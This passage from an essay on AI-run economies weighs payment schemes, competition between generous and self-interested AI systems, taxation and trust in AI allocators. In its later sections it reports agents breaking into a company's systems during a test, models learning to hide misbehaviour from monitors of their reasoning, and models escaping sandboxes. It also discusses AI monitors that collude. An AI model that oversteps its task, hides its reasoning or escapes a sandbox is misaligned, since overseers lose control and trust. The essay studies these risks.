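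People can also game a measure of need. Tess could raise her need from $1,500 to $2,500 by moving out of the shared house, and Oskar would lose money by recovering. O'Neill and colleagues favour services over cash, which would partly solve this. Hardly anybody would fake an illness to get chemotherapy, though plenty of people might exaggerate one to get $5,000. People would still have a reason to exaggerate their need for free housing.

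A rule based on need also leaves open how to distribute what remains once needs are met. If the allocators had $900,000 a month for Mira, Oskar and Tess instead of $9,000, meeting their needs would take 1% of it. O'Neill and colleagues would avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the economy through caps on energy and material use. They want it to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits. Their rule therefore suits an economy that people deliberately keep small better than the gigantic one that Amodei expects.

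O'Neill and colleagues would also use some of the gains from AI to guarantee people jobs that markets undervalue, for example in education, mental health support or environmental restoration. They include a universal basic income among their policies, but worry that it would leave a "meaning vacuum". Job guarantees would still pay people for approved conduct, but in a milder form, because they cover only working hours and a public process could choose the jobs. People may not need these jobs to find meaning, however. O'Neill and colleagues point out that retired people often turn to their communities, to learning and to caring for others.

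### Paying everyone the same

An unconditional payment avoids most of these problems. If everyone gets the same amount whatever they do, people gain nothing from making short visits or inventing illnesses. The only profitable fraud is registering people who don't exist. The allocators would have no reason to monitor how people spend their evenings, and could not punish one person without changing the rule.

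But equal payments don't account for differences in need. Equal shares of $9,000 leave Oskar $2,000 short. To give all three people the $5,000 that he needs, the allocators would have to spend $15,000, two-thirds more. They could afford this in less than four years if the budget grew by 15% a year and the price of his care didn't rise. In a large population, however, a few people need treatment that costs a hundred times as much as ordinary living expenses. Paying everyone that amount would be absurd, so some payments would still have to depend on need.

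An equal payment also wouldn't reward people for what they do, so Tess would get no more for her 18 hours of coaching and repairs than someone who did none. But Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and says he happily spends time on video games, swimming and talking to friends, none of which produces economic value. If most people are like him, they will need an income when wages disappear but won't need an AI system to reward them for anything. His view of meaning therefore weakens the case for his secondary economy over a large UBI.

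There is still a case for some rewards, because people want things from each other that machines may not be able to supply, and a little money might encourage neighbours to visit or coach. Such rewards would do the least harm if people also received an unconditional payment that was enough to live on, with additional support for those like Oskar. Mira could then turn down an extra $500 if she didn't want anyone assessing her friendships. Under Amodei's suggestion, though, the AI allocators would also decide whether to keep the unconditional payment.

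## Whether competition among AI systems wears the transfers away

AI systems that give resources to people may not stay in charge of the economy. A system that gives resources away has less to invest than one that keeps everything, so it grows more slowly. If the two kinds compete for long enough, the ones that keep everything will own nearly all the resources, even if no system's goals change.

Suppose all AI systems earn 20% a year on what they own. Keepers reinvest all of it and grow by 20% a year. Givers transfer a tenth of their earnings to people and grow by 18%. If givers start with 90% of all the resources that AI systems own, the ratio of their resources to the keepers' after $t$ years is

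$$9\times\left(\frac{1.18}{1.20}\right)^t$$

This is about 1.7 after 100 years, so givers then hold 63% of the resources. After 300 years they hold about 5%.

An expected loss of about 1.7% a year would stop the keepers from outgrowing the givers. A keeper that grew from 100 to 120 and then lost 1.7% would end the year with 118, the same as a giver. The next table shows how the dates change if AI systems grow much faster and givers still transfer a tenth of their earnings.

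| Keepers' growth | Givers' growth | Givers hold half after | Givers hold 5% after | Loss that stops the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 18% a year | 131 years | 306 years | 1.7% a year |
| 200% a year | 180% a year | 32 years | 75 years | 6.7% a year |
| 100% a month | 90% a month | 3.6 years | 8.4 years | 5% a month |

The transfers don't shrink while this happens. In the first row they grow by 18% a year, as fast as the givers do. People would still find it harder and harder to compete with keepers for land and energy. No economy can grow by 20% a year for 300 years, since it would end up more than $10^{23}$ times as large. Once AI systems are using all the land and energy, keepers can expand only by taking it from givers, and the transfers then shrink too.

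Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more broadly that natural selection produces altruism only in limited situations, and that AI development is not one of them. He also claims that competition may weaken people's safety measures until natural selection largely determines which AI systems survive. Selfishness in this sense doesn't require malice. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an AI system that automates a job and leaves people unemployed has behaved selfishly even if it doesn't know what a human is.

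All of this assumes that AI systems that keep more resources spread faster, which Mohseni lists among his unproven assumptions. The assumption is plausible for AI systems that own their earnings and can buy more compute with them, but less obviously true of today's systems, which spread when a company decides to run more copies.

### When one AI system cares less than the others

Competition can reduce the transfers even if every AI system cares about people. Each wants people to do well, no matter which system provides the resources, so each would prefer that the others provide them. If they all care equally, they can solve this by each giving the same fraction of their resources. None of them then gains on the others, and people's share stays constant.

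One AI system that cares less can break this arrangement. Suppose two systems each have a capability of $\kappa=100$, and people need a tenth of all resources to reach the pre-AI baseline. The first system has a care of 0.99 and would like people to have 23% of resources. The second has a care of 0.96, just below the threshold of 0.965, and would like them to have 9%. As long as the first system provides the 23%, the second gives nothing and grows faster. Eventually the first owns less than 23% of all resources. It then gives away everything it has, but people's share keeps falling until it reaches 9% and the second system starts giving.

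People end up slightly below the baseline. If the second system had a care of 0.90, it would never start paying, and people's share would fall toward zero.

Mohseni proves that people's share will fall to the baseline level or lower if even one AI system with resources is at or below the threshold. The requirement for care therefore applies to every AI system that owns a lot, not to the average one. But the AI systems in his model choose each year's gift without considering later years. An AI system that foresaw its own decline might give less now to stay large.

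He also simulates competition among AI systems as they become more capable and less dependent on people. At the start, 80% of the AI population has a care value of at least 0.99. If these proportions never change, people's average payoff drops below the pre-AI baseline three-quarters of the way through the transition. With slow selection this happens 68% of the way through, and with fast selection 29%.

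### Catching the keepers

Suppose monitors detect a keeper with probability $q$ and take a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. If $x_a$ is the fraction of resources that givers hand over, a few keepers can spread among many givers only if

$$\sigma q < x_a$$

In the example with 18% and 20% growth, givers hand over 2 out of every 120, so $x_a$ is 1.7%. Monitors that caught one keeper in 20 each year and took 40% of its resources would impose an expected loss of 2%, which is more than the 1.7% keepers save by not giving.

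An expected loss of 2% may not remain enough to stop keepers from spreading if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because keepers won't report each other. When a tenth of the AI systems are keepers, the expected loss is nine-tenths of 2%, or 1.8%, and keepers still die out. When a fifth are keepers, it is 1.6%, and they take over. The tipping point in this example is one-sixth. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. He also expects detection to become harder as AI systems become more capable, which would lower the tipping point.

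Givers could also punish keepers by refusing to trade with them. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tested this in a simulation of 100 farms, each run by a language model (OpenAI's gpt-6-luna) that followed a short list of written principles. Half the farms grew barley and half grew hops, so a farm had to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm then decided how much beer to give to people and how much to spend on expanding. In each round 40 farms died, and the farms that had spent the most on expansion were the most likely to replace them with new farms that followed their own principles.

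All the farms in a run began with the same list. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds each.

| Principles at the start | Beer given to people | Share of all beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people at least half | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
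| The same, but share less and refuse less when few others share | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Refusing to trade helped people but didn't stop the decline. With each of the first three lists, farms were giving people only about 6% of their beer by the last 20 rounds.

Chassang explains why the second list fails. A farm that shares its beer but trades with everyone loses nothing by being lenient, so lenient farms can spread, and keepers then find partners again. The third list tries to prevent this by excluding lenient farms as well. But keepers then grow faster than strict farms if they make up more than a third of all farms. At exactly a third, a strict farm completes two-thirds of its trades and reinvests half of the beer, which gives it as much for expansion as a keeper that trades only with other keepers. The fourth list lets farms share less beer and refuse fewer trades during bad periods so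 that they can survive.

Selection was not the only cause of the decline, because each round also required a quarter of the farms to rewrite one principle from scratch, using only their latest results. If each of the ten possible places on the list was equally likely to be chosen, a farm would have to rewrite its sharing rule about once in 40 rounds. Most farms could have lost the rule within 100 rounds even if sharing had not put them at a disadvantage.

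The method also requires AI systems to see each other's principles and to need each other as partners. Chassang accepts that the method can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated. An economy run by a few giant firms would have hardly any outside partners that could refuse to trade.

### What developers and customers select for

People currently decide which AI systems spread. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this makes AI the opposite of selfish, because developers and users select systems for their usefulness. It predicts that AI systems will be submissive and flatter their users rather than compete with them for resources. On this view, AI is more like a dog than a wolf, because people choose which dogs breed. Mohseni accepts the comparison with domestication, and counts it as a sanction when a developer retires a system or a customer stops using it.

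This describes the present well, but an AI system can be useful to its customer without being generous to everyone else. A woman choosing an AI system to invest her savings has a good reason to prefer one that earns her 20% over one that earns her 18% because it also supports strangers. Customers may also choose what is bad for them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns of a "survival of the most addictive". And if people make only 5% of all purchases, as in the earlier example of an economy without customers, AI systems will mostly be selecting each other.

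*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) identifies a way people could make generosity benefit AI systems. If many copies of an AI system fail together and people first restore the systems that have helped them, helping people works like insurance against such failures.

Suppose a failure strikes after every 19 years of normal growth. Keepers will have grown 38% more than givers by then. If people restore all the givers but only 70% of the keepers, the givers come out slightly ahead. If keepers can instead rebuild 80% of what they lost without help, they stay ahead.

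The insurance therefore works only while AI systems need people's help and people can tell which systems give and which don't. Lo and Zhao show that competition can undermine both conditions. AI systems may invest in restoring themselves, or become so numerous that people can help only a few of them. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and they benefit even if they leave it to others.

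Harsher penalties don't necessarily solve this. In the model, AI systems comply only if the penalty is large enough to discourage keeping resources but not so large that hiding becomes the better option. Lo and Zhao point to a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal it. Good conduct produced by restricting AI systems also wears away once the restrictions end, unless something else continues to reward it.

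### Binding agreements

If all AI systems had to give the same fraction, none would fall behind by giving. AI systems that care about people would have a reason to sign such an agreement, because each would give up something but all the others would contribute too. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition that drives natural selection, though he says the coordination would have to be unprecedented.

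In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models cooperate. They gave 15 models 1,535 stories in which two parties each choose between two actions without knowing what the other will do. In one prisoner's dilemma, two companies with powerful AI platforms each decide whether to protect human jobs or automate everything. Each company gains by automating, but both lose if they both automate.

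When two copies of a model played each other, they reached the outcome with the highest total benefit in 61% of all stories, but in only 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated with its copy in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%.

Cobben and colleagues then used the same answers to calculate the results of mixed pairs. Mixing mainly lowered the results of the more cooperative models. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best outcome in 88% of all stories with its copy but in only 67% with other models, while Grok's rate rose from 35% to 39%. These figures measure the joint result, not what each player earned, and a model that starts near 100% has little room to rise. Still, a player that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with a partner that defects always gets the worst result for itself, so the cooperative models would be the ones losing resources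 in a competitive economy.

Models also cooperated much less without a story. When Cobben and colleagues showed 14 of the models only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, joint cooperation fell from about half of the cases to about 3%. Claude 4.5 Opus went from 98% to zero. This may only mean that an abstract game gives no reason to sacrifice points. But AI systems that traded with each other might also receive mostly numbers, with no indication that people depended on the outcome.

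Agreements helped some models, depending on the kind of agreement. In a test with six models, a recommendation from a trusted mediator raised the rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while telling a model that the other side had signed a binding contract raised it by only 3 points. In stories modelled on the game of chicken, where both players crash if neither swerves, such contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, because models that believed the other side had to swerve often drove straight on. An agreement to support people would therefore have to bind every AI system and penalise those that broke it, since a promise by some of them could encourage the rest to keep more for themselves.

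The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and they played each game once. Later models may cooperate better, especially if they expect to play each other again. An AI system that doesn't care about people would have no reason to want the agreement, so someone would have to force it to join.

A single AI system that controlled everything would not need an agreement, because no keeper could outgrow it. But people would depend entirely on how much it cared about them, with no rival to turn to. Competition might also continue among its copies. Selfish ideas can spread from one AI agent to another even if neither gains resources. Chassang gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The agents shared discoveries on a message board. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However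 task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack clearly unethical and refused to take part.

### Givers that save

Givers fall behind in the first example because their transfers grow as fast as their resources, but they could let the transfers grow more slowly. Suppose givers start with 90 and keepers with 10, and both still earn 20% a year. Givers transfer 1.8 to people in the first year, as before, but then raise the amount by only 5% a year. Their share of resources falls from 90% to just under 89% and stays there for as long as the economy grows at this rate.

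Transfers to people cost generous AI systems very little because the transfers soon become tiny compared with what the systems own. People's income would still grow more than elevenfold in 50 years. This is a strong argument against the claim that competition must eliminate generous AI systems.

Keepers may also spend resources on goals of their own. A keeper that turned 3% of its resources into paperclips every year would grow by about 17%, more slowly than a giver growing by 18%. Competition favours systems that save more, whatever they eventually do with the savings, so the most dangerous rival is an AI system whose only goal is to expand.

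But AI systems would still outbid people for more and more of the land and energy. Givers would still own most of the resources, so they could prevent this by handing over enough land and power stations at the start, or by raising the transfers whenever people fell behind. If growth slowed to 5%, givers would also have to choose between giving less and letting their own share of the resources shrink.

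An AI system could go further and invest everything now in order to give more later. It would then grow as fast as a system that keeps everything for itself, but people would have to live on something else in the meantime. They would also have trouble telling the two apart, because a system that never intended to give anything could make the same promise. A penalty for not giving would affect both, since neither would be giving anything yet.

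## Whether governments could keep the transfers going

A government could tax all AI systems at the same rate, which would have the same effect as a binding agreement without needing selfish systems to join. Lawmakers, rather than AI allocators, would then decide on the transfers, and people would depend on the state's willingness to pay them.

### What a tax has to reach

Governments in rich countries raise most of their revenue by taxing wages and consumer spending. If AI takes over human work, the revenue from wages disappears just when more people need support. The table below shows this for a government that taxes every kind of income at 30%. The income shares are hypothetical, but they change as Growiec and colleagues expect under full automation.

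| Kind of income | Share of all income today | The tax raises | Share under full automation | The tax raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60% | 18% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Physical capital, including robots and compute | 35% | 10.5% | 98% | 29.4% |
| AI services | 5% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.3% |

Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at the ownership of physical capital, or the income from it, will then reduce inequality. This slightly overstates their results, since taxes on land, energy and consumption also reduce inequality in their summary, though less strongly or less reliably.

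They favor a token tax least. It would charge for the use of AI models by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads or writes. At first it could reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. But they expect AI services to earn a shrinking share of income, so the tax would eventually raise almost nothing. That conclusion assumes the tax falls only on the software's earnings. The price of a token also has to cover the chips that produced it, so a real token tax might keep collecting some of the income from compute.

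Owners can avoid capital taxes by moving their capital abroad or hiding what it earns. Land is easier to tax because it can't be moved. Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal to cap the number of robots and the amount of compute, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so they would find it harder to hide their capital from the tax office.

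### A payment or a share

How much a UBI reduces inequality depends on who pays for it. If one person earns 10 and another earns 100, giving each of them 20 leaves the gap at 90. If the 40 comes from the richer person's capital income, the gap shrinks to 50.

The payment must also grow with the economy. Suppose capital income is $50,000 per person and the government pays everyone $20,000 of it. If capital income grows by 15% a year, it reaches about $818,000 per person after 20 years. A payment fixed at $20,000 would fall from 40% of capital income to 2.4%. A payment raised only in line with consumer prices might not keep up with the cost of land and energy. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying a UBI to capital income.

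UBC does this automatically, since people receive a share of the income from capital instead of a sum that lawmakers set. It also changes who owns capital, whereas a UBI funded by a capital tax redistributes only the income. In the extreme case, a 100% tax on capital income, divided equally, would pay everyone as much as equal ownership of all capital.

In less extreme cases, Growiec and colleagues expect a tax to face more resistance. Owners would have a reason to lobby for a UBI that grew more slowly than their profits. UBC would have to prohibit people from selling their claims, because otherwise the claims could soon end up with a few owners again.

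*Controlling the capital after AGI*, by Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI, compares such schemes by how much control they give people over the capital itself. A UBI gives them very little, because voters only choose the lawmakers who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, gives the state shareholder votes and dividends even if a company moves abroad. With UBC, people can hold the votes and receive the dividends themselves.

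The most extreme version would let the owners of some machines shut them down with a kill switch, much as workers stop production by going on strike. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly as an illustration and warn of immense risks if governments did it badly. But it would address a weakness in the bargaining described earlier, which required the damage people could threaten to grow with the AI economy. If 15% of all machines had switches, their owners could stop about 15% of output however large the economy grew, as long as the law also required switches on new machines and nobody learned to disable them.

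Governments could also pay people a UBI and let them choose whether to buy shares with it. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why this might not be enough. People used to living on wages might save too little, and small investors might not get access to private companies. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few owners who could use swarms of drones to gain political power, in which case each person's shares would benefit other people too.

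### How much to take from AI systems

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the future into two stages. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) In the first stage, wages shrink but people still do most of the consuming, and they would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction of people's money whether they spend it now or later, so unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital, it doesn't discourage saving. They would tax AI services that people buy for themselves but exempt those that businesses use in production.

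They also suggest that governments buy shares in AI companies early on, or spread ownership through UBC. The shares will earn only modest returns if AI disappoints, but they will probably pay more if it replaces most workers, just as tax revenue from wages collapses.

Consumption taxes fail in the second stage, when AI systems take a growing share of output for their own purposes. If an owner earns 1,000, spends 50 and reinvests 950, a tax that takes a fifth of spending raises only 10. The government then has to tax AI systems' capital directly. A high rate raises more revenue today but leaves less capital to grow.

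Korinek and Lockwood model this as a harvest. One AI entity owns all capital, $K$. After the entity has spent what it wants on its own goals, the rest grows by a factor $R$ each year, and the government takes a fraction $\tau$:

$$\text{people's income}=\tau RK,\qquad \text{next year's capital}=(1-\tau)RK$$

With $K=100$ and $R=1.2$, different rates give people the following incomes:

| Tax on AI capital | First year | Ten years later | Thirty years later |
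|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 20 | 335 |
| 11% | 13.2 | 25 | 95 |
| 20% | 24 | 16 | 7 |

If every doubling of income is worth the same to people, the best rate is

$$\tau^{*}=1-\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the value people put on a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. Common estimates of $\beta$ put the rate at about 4%, however fast the AI economy grows. If later doublings matter less to people than earlier ones, they have less reason to make a rich future even richer, and the best rate in this example could be 11%.

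Korinek and Lockwood point out that an AI running the economy purely for people's benefit could use the same formula. Amodei's allocators would then distribute about 4% of the economy's capital each year, a more specific plan than any in his essay.

However, 4% could be far too little at the start. In the earlier economy with machines worth 400, people consumed 80 a year before AI took over. With 20% growth, a 4% tax would give them about 19 in the first year, and they would need ten years to get back to 80. The formula doesn't account for the minimum people need to survive, so a government would have to start with a higher rate or find the money elsewhere.

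The model also assumes that the AI entity pays the tax. The entity decides how much to spend and invest, but it can't refuse to pay, hide its capital or influence the government. A real government would need a way to make the owner of everything obey, and would need to be willing to use that power on people's behalf.

### Why states have looked after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments might stop wanting to keep the transfers going. It observes that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it also happens because these systems can't function without people, and that this dependence may matter more than people's deliberate choices.

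A state needs people to earn the income it taxes, to interpret its rules as officials and judges, and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even dictators need people to staff their security services. A government that wants a productive workforce and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

If AI systems do this work, the state loses those reasons. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and advise them on existing ones. An automated police force could predict protests and stop them early. The state would lose less by ignoring people and could do so more easily.

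Next, the systems stop correcting each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profits to influence lawmakers and public opinion, and friendlier laws bring them more profit. Countries or companies that hold back can fall behind those that don't. In this way, people could end up unable to influence what happens or even to feed themselves, although no AI system had rebelled and each had done roughly what its users asked.

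Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live on state support, they rely on the state to keep the economy serving them, and the state is under similar pressure. The state also gains leverage over people. A bookkeeper who goes from paying taxes to living on a UBI can no longer threaten to stop working, and the government can threaten to stop her payments.

All this is plausible but hard to test, because no state has ever been able to do without people. The closest thing to a test is countries that depend on oil revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues mention briefly.

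### Countries that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025) build their case on this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxing its people. Ordinary people's living standards often improve less in such countries than in those with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine's explanation is that powerful organisations invest in people who bring in money or could remove them from power, and oil makes the first incentive much weaker.

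They expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies. Parents may always prefer human teachers, for example, but a government that earns nothing from educated citizens has little financial reason to pay for schools. Countries also compete, so one that taxed its AI companies to fund a UBI could fall behind one that didn't.

Researchers disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001, using data from 113 countries, that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep much more of the money. If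 they are right, the harm depends on who receives the income from a resource.

Institutions also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic avoided the damage. Norway is the best-known example. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

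Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from companies instead of people. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, while mining provides about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. Norway and the Congo have almost the same share but very different governments, so the share alone is a poor warning sign.

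Norway is also weaker evidence about full automation than its wealth suggests. Spending 3% of the fund each year would provide about $9,000 per person, which is not enough to live on there. Most Norwegians still support themselves by working, and the state still taxes them. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can manage a large resource income well, but not that it would keep doing so if its people contributed no work or taxes.

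Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better test of what rulers do when they don't need their people's money. Both were very poor in the 1970s, a single autocrat ruled each for decades, and both later earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell from 263 but was still 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

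Eibl and Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine draw on for this comparison, attribute the difference to whether rulers felt threatened. Those who feared a revolt built welfare states to prevent it, as in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies, while those who felt safe usually kept the money. The Gulf states therefore show that a government can support people generously without needing their taxes. But these governments seem to do so because people could revolt, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to remove that threat.

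### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is a rare case of a democracy that pays people directly out of resource income. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received an equal dividend each year, whether or not they work. Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980, yet it holds competitive elections. This counts against a simple version of the argument, in which representation disappears once a government stops taxing wages. But Alaskans pay federal taxes, and the state still needs them as workers.

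The dividend has been popular enough to survive for more than 40 years, but its size has depended on politics. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker cut it from about $2,050 to $1,022. Critics of the cut sued, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that lawmakers have to approve the money each year, as they do for other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising larger dividends, but the legislature has often spent the money on schools and other services instead. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although consumer prices had more than tripled.

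Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal from being spent, but it doesn't guarantee the dividend. People living on a UBI or a state-run fund could likewise see their payments shrink even if the wealth stayed safe. A constitution could also guarantee the payments, with a formula that ties them to capital income, but this would make it harder for lawmakers to pay for schools or respond to a crisis.

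Even so, the fight was over how to divide public money between two things Alaskans wanted, and nobody proposed leaving them without enough to live on. Most of them also had other income. A $1,000 cut is unpleasant for a family with two wages, but losing half of a UBI would be a disaster for a family with no other income. Voters who depended on a UBI would fight much harder to keep it, but the government would also have much more leverage over them.

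### Where the comparison with oil fails

In some ways, AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so a far-sighted ruler has a reason to educate people for whatever comes next, but Drago and Laine note that this reason disappears with AI. An oil state also needs engineers, officials and soldiers, whom AI could replace.

AI could be better than oil in other ways. Many oil states were poor and undemocratic when the money arrived, whereas AI may transform several rich democracies at about the same time. Governments might grow stingy if they no longer needed people's taxes, but they could also afford to be generous, because the same UBI would take a far smaller share of a much larger economy. Politicians who wanted to win elections would give up very little by continuing to pay it.

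The comparison also assumes that the government controls the wealth. A ruler can guard an oil well with soldiers, and the oil cannot act on its own. In an AI-run economy, AI systems might own the data centres and robots, choose which country to work in, and run the tax office. A government could then remain loyal to its people but be unable to collect taxes. Amodei's suggestion raises this problem more directly than the story of a selfish ruler does, because it already puts AI systems in control of production.

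### Pensioners, voters and auditors

Drago and Laine accept that cultures, governments and institutions have a lot of inertia, so a state with an incentive to abandon people may not do so. But they think states will follow their incentives in the long run. Trammell and Ho doubt that abandonment is inevitable, because nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work earns little, such as disabled people and especially the elderly.

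Government transfers can last even among selfish taxpayers. If a rich person cheats on their taxes, the other taxpayers fund a legal system that forces that person to pay. They keep funding it because it would punish them too if they stopped. This arrangement need not collapse once nobody works.

Pensions are good evidence that people don't have to be productive to receive support. But most workers expect to grow old, and many have parents who would otherwise need their help, so they benefit from pensions even while paying for them. A company run by AI systems wouldn't benefit in either way, so pensions are more reassuring evidence if people still own the companies and pay the taxes than if AI systems do. Support for people who have been disabled since birth is harder to explain by self-interest, and suggests that concern for others also keeps such payments going.

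Voters who lost their jobs would also keep their legal rights. They would be nearly the whole electorate, and almost all of them would want the payments to continue. Governments have adapted their finances to major economic shifts before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives the welfare state of the late 19th century, modern income taxes and value added tax as examples, although some came late. But states still needed workers then, and a late response would be more dangerous if people lost their leverage in the meantime. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to pass a tax on AI before their incentive to help people disappears.

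AI could also make governments easier to watch. Today hardly anyone has time to read a budget of several thousand pages. If every citizen had an AI system working for them, it could check their payment against the legal formula and flag a budget change that would reduce it by 3% a year. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates of this kind, along with faster and more representative democratic processes. They regard limits on AI's influence, including taxes, mostly as a way to gain time.

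Such delegates would help most when a government's misconduct would otherwise go unnoticed. They would help less against a government that cut payments openly and no longer feared an election. People would then need courts that ruled against it and police who enforced the ruling. If AI systems did that work, voters' rights would depend on whether those systems followed the law when the government ordered them to break it.

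## What trust in the AI allocators would rest on

A court ruling against an AI allocator helps people only if somebody can make the allocator obey it. Perhaps nobody could under Amodei's suggestion, in which case people would have to trust the allocators in a stronger sense than they trust most institutions today.

The political scientist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that we mostly trust people who have a reason to take our interests into account. Usually, the reason is that they want to keep the relationship going. A woman can trust her grocer to sell her fresh milk because he wants her to come back. She can do this without thinking highly of his character, as long as she is able to shop elsewhere.

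Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) discusses people who can't go elsewhere, and distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. A shopper who counts on her grocer's fear of health inspectors is only relying on him, but if she counts on his goodwill, she trusts him and accepts that he could harm her. Trust usually also involves discretion, as when parents leave a baby with a sitter and let her use her own judgement. The baby is an extreme case, since it depends completely on adults and has no power over them.

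Most economic trust today is the kind Hardin describes. A bookkeeper depends on an employer she can leave, shops that want her money and a government she can help vote out. If she lived on transfers from allocators that needed nothing from her, she would have no leverage over them and could count only on their goodwill. They would also have enormous discretion over her income.

People already trust others in situations where they are helpless. A patient under anaesthetic can't punish the surgeon, but a medical board or a court can, and neighbours can report parents who neglect a baby. If AI allocators ran the economy, there might be nobody to hold them accountable except other AI systems.

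Baier also proposed that trust is healthy, roughly, if it would survive each side knowing what the other was relying on. If allocators treated people well only because they expected people to catch them otherwise, trust in them would fail this test, because it would collapse once the allocators learned that nobody could do anything about mistreatment.

To have good reason to trust the allocators, people would need to know that the allocators' values were what they seemed, that these values would hold once the allocators had power, and that later versions would share them. People would also need to know that they could correct the allocators' mistakes.

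### Whether the values are what they seem

Some developers now publish the values they want their models to have. In January 2026 Anthropic released a constitution for its model Claude. The document is 84 pages long, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Anthropic calls it a crucial part of training in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), but says Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Amodei thought a feasible goal for 2026 was to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the constitution's spirit.

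A published standard tells outsiders what the developer wants and helps them recognise when a model departs from it, but it is not evidence that the model will comply. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that he would not say Claude follows the constitution 100% of the time. Harvard Gazette describes an incident in which a Claude model mistook the real internet for a simulated one and released harmful software on it, which arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute rules. The harm may have been unintended, but an allocator that mistook a real town for a simulated one could also starve it unintentionally.

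Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* might not apply to an allocator. In the preface, Anthropic says it wrote the document for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and an allocator would presumably be specialised. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain noted at the Harvard event that the document isn't a constitution in the lawyer's sense, because its authority doesn't come from the people it affects. That matters more for an allocator whose judgement is meant to derive from human values than for a chatbot.

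Developers also test how models behave and publish the results in a "system card" with each release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

The next model did much better in one kind of test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. The models could solve most tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

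This is real progress if the tests measure what they appear to. Anthropic itself wrote in November 2026 that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). It warned that results can depend on small choices, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. GPT-4o's fairness judgments similarly changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave it a list of finished divisions.

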